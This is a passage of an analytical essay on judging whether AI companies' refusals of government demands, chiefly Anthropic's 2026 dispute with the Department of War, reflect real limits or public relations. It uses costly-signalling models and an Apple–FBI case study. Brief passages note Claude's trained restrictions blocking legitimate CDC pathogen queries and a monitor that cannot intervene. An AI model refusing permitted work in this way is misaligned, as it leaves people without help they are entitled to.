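# How to judge whether an AI company's refusal of a government is a real limit or public relations

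## The question, and how contracts limit military use of AI

Companies that build artificial intelligence models sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies, usually on terms that rule out some uses. Sometimes a government wants one of those uses anyway, and the company refuses in public. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day the defence secretary,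 Pete Hegseth, called the refusal "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" in a post. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California included the whole post in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits Anthropic brought over the penalties that followed.

Someone with no access to either side had little evidence to judge by, because a company would have published much the same statement whether it had a real red line or was positioning. A red line is a use of its product that a company will refuse whatever the customer offers or threatens. A company that is positioning takes a public stand for its reputation and would drop it rather than accept a net loss.

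It helps to separate sincerity from bindingness. A limit is sincere if the company holds it for the reasons it gives. How binding it is depends on whether it would stop anything in practice and whether the company could drop it at will. People often confuse the two. Hegseth did so within a few lines when he followed the remark about virtue-signalling by writing that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Both charges could be true, but they need different evidence. An outsider can look for motives and old records to judge whether the refusal is for show, but has to read the contract and learn who controls the software to find out whether the company has a veto.

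Whether a company means a limit and whether the limit constrains it are separate questions. A chief executive may truly believe that no model should pick human targets, but if the model runs on a closed military network that the company cannot see into, that belief may stop nothing. Another chief executive may not care about the matter and announce a red line because it is good publicity. People join the company because of it, and customers sign up. Two years later, dropping the line might cost more than the military contract is worth, so the company keeps it even though nobody ever meant it.

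### Why a company might refuse

A company may refuse a government for reasons other than conscience or publicity. Amodei's statement gives both a moral reason and a technical one. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up. His objection on weapons is mostly about reliability. He called partly autonomous weapons vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's models are not good enough to run them. A company that raised this technical objection in good faith could sign once the models improved enough, but better models would not resolve a moral objection.

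A supplier with no moral views could also refuse because it fears legal liability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an earlier ruling in the same case, Anthropic believed that Claude might retrieve far more information than its users intended and so accidentally break civil liberties law.

Refusing a government can also help a company recruit AI researchers, who can be choosy about where they work. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes a letter in which Google employees wrote that the company's plan to do drone-imagery work for the Pentagon would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". In 2026, workers at OpenAI and Google backed Amodei's stand in an open letter (Fortune, 2026). A company that competes with both for researchers gains something from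 that support, whatever its chief executive believes.

A refusal can also be a bargaining position. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks and kept two, which could mean that it was defending the restrictions it cared about or that it was negotiating shrewdly.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was one of the department's main negotiators, wrote in an internal memorandum that Anthropic was using the talks for its "own public relations". Amodei lent this suspicion some support when he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation and revenue had only grown since it took its stand, as Allyn (2026) reported for NPR.

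These motives usually mix, and an outsider probably won't learn much by looking for a single true one. An executive who holds a principle will also notice that it helps with hiring, and may not know how much each consideration weighs. It is more useful to ask whether the company would still refuse if its reputation had nothing to gain, as in a secret negotiation that no reporter, recruit or customer would ever hear about. A company that was only positioning itself would sign, while one with a red line would refuse and lose the money. This test can't distinguish moral principle from legal caution, since either would lead the company to refuse, but it does separate both from publicity. Nobody can run the experiment, but a refusal that publicly does the company serious harm can sometimes stand in for it, which is the idea behind the theory of costly signals.

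### How a model reaches a military user

How binding a contract's limits are depends a great deal on how the model reaches its user. A defence ministry can deal with the developer directly, as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. But much of the supply has gone through other companies. US defence and intelligence agencies got Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors build Claude into their own products.

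Anthropic hands over a finished model. Cloud providers and the department test it, and then it runs inside the government's secure systems, some of which have no connection to the outside. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that from then on it cannot alter the model, shut it down, or read what users type. The model does not change by itself either. An update requires training a new model and testing it again.

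Anthropic has a usage policy, a set of contract terms that restrict what customers may do with the model. The law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that such policies are common among AI vendors. Government users of Claude get an addendum that lifts some of the civilian restrictions. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained prohibited. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan described the policy as "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both, which may mean that its general wording covered them without a clause naming each. On partner platforms, the partners agreed to the policy, so the analysts or soldiers using Claude may never have made any commitment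 to Anthropic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit". Such a limit works only if someone notices a breach and acts on it, and Anthropic is badly placed to do either. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Even if a leak revealed a breach, Anthropic might not be free to stop work. Trope explains that where the federal acquisition rules govern a contract, the government can require a supplier to keep working until the dispute is over, and a supplier that stops is probably in breach itself.

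A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, which works even if nobody notices the request. But training is imperfect, and models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. Trained limits can also block legitimate requests. The Internet Governance Project, a group that writes on internet policy, gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reason to ask about pathogens but found Claude's restrictions an obstacle. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. Some red lines are also hard to train in. Mass surveillance, for example, is defined by its scale, but a request to summarise one person's movements looks the same whether it is the only one that day or one of ten million.

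Two federal courts have emphasized different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government tasks more than once. It upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California court, ruling on a parallel measure under a different statute, stressed that Anthropic cannot control a model once it has delivered it. These descriptions of the technology are compatible, because the D.C. Circuit's concerns what happens before delivery and the California court's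 concerns what happens after. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November 2026 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

To show that it was no threat, Anthropic had to prove that it could neither watch nor interfere with what the department did. That same evidence is the best reason to think that its contractual limit, however sincere, is weak.

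### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause, also written as "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the company. Officials asked Anthropic for one in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI to the department's three million civilian and military staff.

The demand then became general policy. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). It also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It rules out models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way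 of truthful answers, and makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying. This was a change of course for the administration, which, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. Unlike a supplier, a government that misuses a weapon can be voted out. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Commanders also need to know beforehand whether a tool will work. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit pointed to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way, which left the department unsure what it could rely on.

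The trouble is that "lawful" uses can include a lot. Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Rosen notes that the rule requiring rigorous tests of lethal autonomous weapon systems is a Pentagon directive, not a statute. The Pentagon can therefore change it, though Rosen adds that this is usually slow. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, argues that the clause shifts the job of managing risk onto the government. A supplier that accepts the clause can still announce its own limits, but the government gives up nothing if those limits forbid only what the law already forbids.

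### Who needs the answer

Legislators probably have the greatest need to tell a real limit from public relations, because they could write a law that would make the guessing unnecessary. In a letter to Hegseth on 27 February, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) warned that the ultimatum to Anthropic risked sidestepping Congress's oversight. Legislators who trust a limit that does not bind will leave the gap in the law open, while those who dismiss a real limit as public relations may fail to act when the department removes the only restriction in force.

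For a military customer, the more expensive mistake is to treat a red line as a bluff, build systems around the model, and then have to replace it. The opposite mistake is to give up a good product that a little more negotiation would have secured. Business customers also needed to know whether Anthropic would settle or fight, and more than a hundred contacted the company after the government moved to designate it a supply chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems and may be shut out of defence procurement.

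An employee who turned down better pay to work at a company with red lines has made a bad trade if those lines were only public relations. Employees who quit because they wrongly believe the lines are fake give up their say in keeping them. Investors face the same uncertainty with more money at stake, because a company with real limits will give up revenue when they expect it to compromise. Some investors wanted Anthropic to do this, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists Omidyar Network among those who appeared in support of the company.

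Other governments depend on terms they had no part in negotiating. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, Rosen writes, and NATO and Five Eyes partners have built them into shared platforms, so a dispute in Washington can leave an ally unsure whether it may keep using its own systems. For allies, the wording of the limit matters as much as the motive behind it. Anthropic's red line on surveillance covers Americans, and neither its agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits the mass surveillance of foreign nationals. A British official would therefore be wrong to assume that the refusal protects people in Britain, even if Anthropic was sincere.

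## What a costly refusal can prove

The theory of costly signals comes from a problem in hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an employer could learn something about an applicant's productivity from a diploma, even if the applicant had learned nothing useful in getting it.

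In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, in money, time and effort, and costs the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, which is worth the cost to less productive workers only if y* is below 1, and to more productive workers only if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If the threshold is lower, everyone reaches it, and if it is higher, nobody does, so the employer can't tell the groups apart.

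The sorting works only if the signal costs less for people who have the quality, which Spence called the critical assumption. A diploma that cost everyone the same wouldn't help an employer tell the two groups apart, however expensive it was. So a costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because it would be too costly for a sender without the claimed quality.

A company's announcement that it has a red line is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without loss whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better and nobody checks the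 work closely, she claims high ability whatever the truth, and the firm learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between, where the speaker's and the listener's interests differ somewhat. The speaker reveals the truth only roughly, by saying which of several broad bands it falls in. The talk can be more informative when their interests are closer.

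A company usually wants customers, recruits and regulators to believe in its limits whether or not those limits exist, so its public statements about them are weak evidence. It has more reason to tell its own lawyers and sales staff the truth, because they will plan badly if they are misinformed. An internal email is therefore more likely to be true than a press release, even though it takes just as little effort to write.

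### A model of refusal

Suppose a government demands that a company sign a contract that drops one of its limits. Compared with signing, refusing brings a reputational gain, R, in customers, recruits and goodwill, and an expected loss, L. L is the value of the contract plus the harm from any punishment multiplied by the probability of that punishment. A company with a real limit also suffers a harm, k, if it signs and crosses its own line. This might be an executive's guilty conscience, the resignation of senior staff, or a legal risk that the company takes seriously. A positioner, meaning a company whose limit is only public relations, suffers no such harm.

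A positioner refuses when R > L. A constrained company refuses when R + k > L. There are three possibilities:

- If L is less than R, both kinds of company refuse.
- If L is between R and R + k, only the constrained company refuses.
- If L is more than R + k, both sign.

Refusal separates the two only when R < L < R + k, which corresponds to Spence's range between 1 and 2. L must therefore fall within a range of width k, so a company that cares only a little about its limit will rarely get a chance to prove it. A strict red line would have an infinite k, but most real limits probably have a finite one. A company that gives in to an extreme threat may therefore have had a real limit that it valued less than its survival.

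Suppose a company would lose a $200 million contract by publicly refusing a government's demand but gain $500 million in new business. There is also a chance p that the government will respond with a punishment that costs the company $2 billion. The expected loss from refusing, in millions of dollars, is L = 200 + 2,000p. A positioner refuses only if 500 > 200 + 2,000p, or p is below 0.15. A constrained company that considers crossing the line as bad as losing $600 million refuses if 1,100 > 200 + 2,000p, or p is below 0.45. A refusal therefore distinguishes the two only if the company put the chance of punishment between 15% and 45%. Giving up the contract proves nothing by itself in this example, because the publicity is worth more.

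Here p is the company's own estimate, when it chose, of the chance of punishment. A company that put p at 5% expected to lose $300 million and gain $500 million by refusing, so a positioner would have refused too. If the punishment comes anyway, the company ends up $1.7 billion worse off and appears to have sacrificed a great deal for a principle, when it actually misjudged the government. A company that put p at 40% and still refused accepted an expected loss of $1 billion for a gain of $500 million. That is good evidence of a limit, even if the government never does anything and the refusal looks free in hindsight.

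Losses the company didn't expect can still matter indirectly. Their size may help an outsider work out what the company should have foreseen, especially if the government had made explicit threats. And if the company could end the punishment by giving in, it faces the choice again every month, with a much better idea of what it will lose by refusing.

R can change too. In Spence's model, employers find out how productive their graduates are and adjust what they pay for a diploma. If the public rewards companies for refusing, positioners will start to refuse, and people who notice should reward refusals less. This correction is probably slow for AI companies, because outsiders may never find out which refusals were genuine.

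### How far a refusal should move an outsider

An outsider does not know R, k or what the company expected, so a refusal can only shift the probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Start with a probability of 0.5 that the company is constrained, and suppose that its estimate of p could have been anything from 0 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. On the figures above, a constrained company refuses in 90% of these cases and a positioner in 30%. After a refusal, the probability that the company is constrained is

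(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the publicity is instead worth $1 billion and crossing the line would cost a constrained company only $100 million, the constrained company still refuses in 90% of cases, but a positioner refuses in 80%. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.53 that the company is constrained, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the refusal, even though it looks just as firm as before.

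People who agree about everything that happened can also disagree about the company because they started with different estimates. With the first pair of rates, a sceptic who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.43, while someone who began at 0.5 would reach 0.75.

### Four kinds of cost

The model adds up all the costs of refusing, but when a company incurs them and whether it can avoid them also matter. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a political leader to make a threat believable. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands with a public commitment, so that their own voters will punish them if they back down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these mechanisms differ both in whether the cost comes now or later and in whether it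 depends on what the leader does next. The other two combinations give the mechanisms Quek called installment costs and reducible costs.

A company ties its hands when its chief executive vows in public never to allow some use. The vow costs nothing unless the company breaks it, in which case staff and customers may leave. Handing back a signed contract is a sunk cost, because the money is gone even if the company gives in on the next contract. A company takes on installment costs if it commits to paying outside auditors for ten years to inspect its military sales. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can earn them back by keeping its word. For instance, it might spend $100 million on a version of its model with strict limits built in. It can recover the money from hospitals and banks that want those limits, but it loses the investment if it drops them.

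Two of these mechanisms have obvious weaknesses. A company may stop paying its installments. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for keeping highly intelligent systems under human control, left in May 2024. He said that management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI then disbanded the team. A company can also untie its hands by loosening a commitment it wrote itself. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. The revised policy requires no delay if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The prospect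 of such criticism did not stop Anthropic from loosening its commitment.

Quek also tested how people respond to each mechanism, in online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat involved a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

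| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word help? | Score at cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. Large sunk costs and tied hands also helped, but a large installment cost was not significantly better than none. Comparing the rows is risky because the scores for a cost of zero differ by more than a point, even though zero should mean the same thing in every row. The wording must have influenced people.

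These experiments measured what people believe, and a positioner could learn from them. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants found the threat credible even when it cost nothing. A sacrifice that the company expects to earn back was convincing at both levels of cost. It is reasonable to expect such a company to hold firm, since it has money at stake. But money earned back from new customers belongs in R, and a positioner can earn it as easily as any other company.

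### *Decoding Intentions* and OpenAI's board

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The paper is mostly about governments, but one case study compares how two companies released their language models. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar.

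The paper treated the delay as the more successful signal and counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, it said Anthropic had shown "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off.

The delay is weaker evidence than this suggests. CSET defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something if it backs down, but this omits Spence's condition that the loss must be harder to bear for a company that lacks the quality being signalled. A company with no interest in safety might also have delayed, because its product wasn't ready or it lacked the computing power to serve many users. And before ChatGPT's success in late 2022, nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make, so Anthropic may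 not have expected to lose much. But few people outside the industry were watching, so Anthropic probably didn't expect much publicity either, which counts in its favour.

Helen Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board, and the paper led to a conflict with Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman reprimanded her in an email seen by the New York Times, Futurism reports. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company. According to The Decoder's summary of the New Yorker's account, he then spoke to directors one by one about replacing Toner. The directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as being in favour. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied it was manipulative.

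The board fired Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* says McCauley testified about Altman's honesty with the board, including a false account he gave of her view on removing Toner. The article also lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the board's concerns, so the paper was at most one cause of the firing. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was only a pretext for removing Toner. On this view, her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which could appoint more directors loyal to him.

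### Where costs can mislead

Toner and her co-authors were writing for policymakers, while Altman was worried about a regulator. Companies' public acts also reach audiences with different concerns. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes these acts as signals that spread through a system of workers, governments, universities and think tanks. A recruit may admire a refusal that an investor sees as lost revenue and an allied government sees as a risk to its supplies. S&P Global (2026) reported that commentators noted a sudden rise in interest in Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI's defence agreement helped set off an online campaign to cancel ChatGPT. A company that refuses in public gets this kind of benefit whether it wants it or not, so the benefit does not show that the company refused in order to get it.

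A public vow makes a company's limit more binding, but it can also prevent an outsider from inferring the company's motive from its firmness. Let a be what either kind of company would lose by signing after it had vowed not to. A positioner now refuses when R + a > L, and a constrained company when R + k + a > L. In the first invented example, an a of $700 million raises the positioner's cut-off from a 15% chance of punishment to 50%. Both kinds of company now refuse over the whole range of estimates that the outsider considered possible, so the outsider's probability that the company is constrained stays at 0.5.

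Making the vow may still be informative. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, because anyone who expected to back down would avoid making the commitment. An outsider should therefore ask what the company expected when it made its vow. A company gives up almost nothing by ruling out something that no customer has requested. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, built a model in which mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, and found that bluffing is then possible. Giving up a contract in public also sinks costs and ties hands, so a company that does this may still be bluffing.

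It is also unclear how tightly vows bind. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence that domestic audiences played a crucial role in any of them. If voters often let leaders back down, a company's customers may let it back down too.

Governments also make public commitments. A minister who publicly sets a company a deadline will lose face by extending it, and so may punish the company even if nobody in the ministry thinks it is dangerous. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with public commitments, although this also makes war more likely. If a company and a ministry both commit themselves in public, they will find it harder to reach a settlement that each would have accepted in private.

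A richer company can more easily afford to refuse a government for publicity. A company with $1 billion in annual sales needs to grow by 20% to replace a $200 million contract, but a company with $40 billion needs to grow by only 0.5%, and a week of good publicity might bring in that much. The larger company is also less likely to go bankrupt if it has misjudged how the government will respond. So the dollar size of a loss is a poor guide to whether a refusal reflects a real limit, unless an outsider compares it with what the company stood to gain and how much it could lose and still survive.

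Outsiders also see only some refusals. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) argues that studies of deterrence go wrong when they ignore how states select themselves into disputes. Companies also select themselves into public disputes with governments. One with a firm and well-known limit may never bid for the contract, or the government may not bother to ask. Others refuse in private and settle quietly. Suppose constrained companies refuse 90% of the time but only a third of their refusals become public, while positioners refuse 30% of the time and always publicize it. Each kind then produces a public refusal in 30% of cases, so an outsider who sees one should keep the probability that the company is constrained at 0.5. By the same reasoning, a company that has never publicly refused a government may have strict limits.

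### Six tests

An outsider can use the model to identify six things to check. Some unfavourable results show only that a positioner would have done the same, not that the company is insincere. The refusal is then no longer evidence, and the outsider should return to the starting probability. Evidence that k is small is worse for the company, because it should lower the probability below that starting point.

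**Expected loss.** A refusal can be evidence of a real limit if the company expected, when it refused, to lose more than it would gain (L > R). The government's earlier threats and its treatment of other suppliers help show what the company thought it might lose, and the company's sales forecasts show what it hoped to gain. If executives thought the threat was a bluff, or expected new subscriptions to more than replace the contract, the refusal is not evidence of a real limit. It is not evidence of a fake one either, because a company with a real limit would also have refused on those terms.

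**Real exclusion.** A real limit rules out something that the customer wants and the law allows. If it doesn't, L is close to zero, and the company can improve its reputation while keeping the contract. A limit that only repeats a statute fails this test, as does a ban on something the customer has no use for. However, a customer in a dispute may have its own reasons to deny wanting what the limit bans.

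A refusal is better evidence of a real limit if the company had set the limit and applied it before the dispute became public. A company that enforced a limit in private could expect little reputational gain from doing so. Spence distinguished signals, which a sender can change, from indices, such as age, which it can't. An old contract is like an index, because the company cannot go back and add a clause. The refusal would seem less sincere if the limit first appeared in writing after the story broke, or if the company had earlier waived it for a customer that asked discreetly.

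**Private record.** Comparing emails, drafts and internal memos with the company's public statements can show how much it really minded crossing the line. An email describing the limit as good marketing, or a plan to give it up for a higher price, would be strong evidence that k is small. But executives know that a court may order them to hand over their files, so a memo written after the dispute began deserves less trust than an unguarded one from a year earlier.

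Enforcement depends on who interprets the limit, who can detect a breach, and what happens after one. Besides the two choices in the model, the company can sign a contract that contains the limit but lets the customer decide what it means. The company then keeps both the money and the reputation. Weak enforcement mainly shows that a limit doesn't bind, since a sincere company may have been unable to get better terms. It counts against the company's sincerity if the company could have had inspections or a right to end the contract but didn't ask for them.

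**Durability.** Did the limit last after attention faded or it became harder to keep? R falls over time as publicity fades, and breaking an old promise becomes less embarrassing. A positioner should therefore give in at some point, probably when few people are looking. Dropping or narrowing the limit then would count against the company, unless the reason for it no longer applied, for example because an unreliable model had become reliable.

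An outsider who applies several of these tests needs to check whether they rest on the same evidence. If two independent tests each favour sincerity by three to one, together they raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. If both depend on the same email, the second adds nothing and the probability rises only to 0.75.

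## Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI

Ten years before Hegseth accused Anthropic of virtue-signalling, the US Justice Department made a similar accusation against Apple, telling a court that the company was protecting its brand when it refused to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Outsiders can now check that accusation against a judge's account of Apple's earlier conduct, an official inquiry into the FBI's conduct, and Apple's later decisions.

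### The order and how it ended

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out later that day. The FBI found an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but not the passcode. If Farook had turned on the auto-erase feature, ten wrong guesses would make the data permanently unreadable. The phone also forced a wait between wrong guesses, and each guess had to be entered by hand.

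Apple gave the FBI the backups it held on iCloud, its online storage service, but the latest was from six weeks before the shooting. The phone could no longer make a new one because the county had reset the account's password in the hours after the shooting.

On 16 February 2016, Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers. As The Daily Dot explained, Apple had to write custom software that would turn off auto-erase so that the FBI could try many passcodes. The software also had to remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter them. Only Apple could supply it, because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI sent in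 guesses remotely. Pym issued the order without hearing from Apple, which complained about this to another judge the next day (Apple, 2016).

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, answered within hours in a public letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). He called the software "too dangerous to create", because anyone who obtained it could use it on other iPhones. He also feared that if a court could order Apple to write this software, it might later order the company to intercept messages or switch on a phone's microphone. Apple did not claim that writing the software was impossible.

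The court was due to hear the dispute on 22 March. The day before, the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone, and a week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

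Apple therefore never had to choose between obeying a final order and defying it. Pym had given the company five business days to object, so its refusal was still lawful. Apple risked legal fees and public anger for refusing to help investigate a terrorist attack, but it had no government contract to lose. By the expected-cost test, the refusal alone is only modest evidence of a real limit.

### The marketing charge

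Three days after the order, the Justice Department argued in *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (Decker, Donahue and colleagues, 2016) that Apple could do what the court asked and that its refusal appeared to rest on concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". The motion quoted Apple's website, which had told customers that "unlike our competitors" Apple could not bypass their passcodes.

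Apple had been using privacy to market its products. When it launched iOS 8, the iPhone's operating system, in September 2014, Cook published a letter contrasting Apple with free online services that make money from their users' data. Time noted that hackers had recently stolen celebrities' intimate photos from iCloud, so Apple also had a reputation to repair.

The charge also had a legal purpose. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a judge applying the All Writs Act considers how much the order would burden the company. The prosecutors argued that only the direct cost of complying counts, so damage to Apple's brand would be legally irrelevant. They may also have had the public in mind. They filed before Apple's five days were up and conceded that they did not strictly need another order, though they said the investigation was urgent and Apple had already made its refusal clear.

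In a page of answers to customers' questions, Apple responded "Absolutely not" to the charge that it had refused for marketing reasons, and said the dispute was about protecting its customers. eWeek objected that Cook planned to sell more iPhones to those same customers. Fortune (2016) called the accusation a low blow, but one with "a grain of truth".

Apple had already told a court something different. In late 2015, in a New York case about a drug suspect's phone, it argued that being forced to help could "substantially tarnish the Apple brand", as MacRumors' *New York Judge Rules U.S. Government Can't Force Apple to Unlock* (2016) recalled. Both statements were self-serving, since Apple had a reason to play up the harm to its brand when the New York judge asked about burdens, and to play it down in public. Still, the filing makes the flat denial hard to accept, because Apple evidently thought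 customers might punish it for helping.

### What Apple had done before

Apple used to extract data from locked iPhones when courts ordered it to. Orenstein (2016), the New York judge in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, wrote that it had done so in "at least 70 instances". Apple even gave investigators technical wording for the orders. It later told customers that it had never unlocked an iPhone for the police, only extracted data from some older ones. Investigators got data from the phones either way, so the distinction probably mattered little to the owners.

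From iOS 8 on, the phone encrypted its data with the user's passcode, and Apple's extraction method stopped working. This is the best evidence for Apple on the prior-record test, because Apple had given up an ability that investigators valued 17 months before the San Bernardino order was issued, and an engineering change is harder to reverse than a policy. But Apple could still write software that made the passcode easier to guess, and Pym ordered it to do so.

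Apple's record on older phones is less flattering. The New York suspect's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could have extracted the data as it had before. In October 2015 Orenstein, not Apple, raised doubts that the All Writs Act allowed such an order. He asked for Apple's views, and its first reply addressed only whether the work was feasible and burdensome. Apple argued that the Act gave him no such power only after he asked again. According to JD Supra, Apple explained its earlier compliance by saying that prosecutors had obtained those orders without its participation. By February 2016 it knew of nine more requests, covering twelve devices, and had objected wherever it had received an actual order.

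Apple had extracted data dozens of times and objected only after a judge raised the problem, which a company with a strong objection to extraction would not have done. But Apple started objecting in October 2015, before the San Bernardino attack and in a case with far less publicity, so it did not invent its legal position for Cook's letter. Pym's order also went further than the earlier ones, which relied on an existing method, because it required Apple to build a tool against its own security. Apple's earlier compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether it would have built such a tool.

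The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that in the days before the order Apple had asked the FBI to make its application under seal, but the government made it public (quoted in mirimir's forum thread *Tim Cook*, 2016). If the sources were right, Apple was willing to argue the case where customers couldn't see it, which suggests that it wasn't seeking publicity. But a sealed case would also have let Apple give in without the public noticing, so the request doesn't prove that Apple would have kept refusing.

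Orenstein ruled for Apple on 29 February. He reasoned that a court could not use the All Writs Act to give the government a power that Congress had considered granting and had not granted. Even if the Act did apply, he would have refused the order, because Apple was too remote from the crime, the burden was unjustified and the government had not shown that it needed the help. His decision did not bind Pym, and the two judges' orders left it unsettled whether the law allowed what the FBI wanted. A good legal case makes Apple's refusal weaker evidence of sincerity, because Apple risked less by refusing if it was likely to win.

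### Whether the FBI needed Apple

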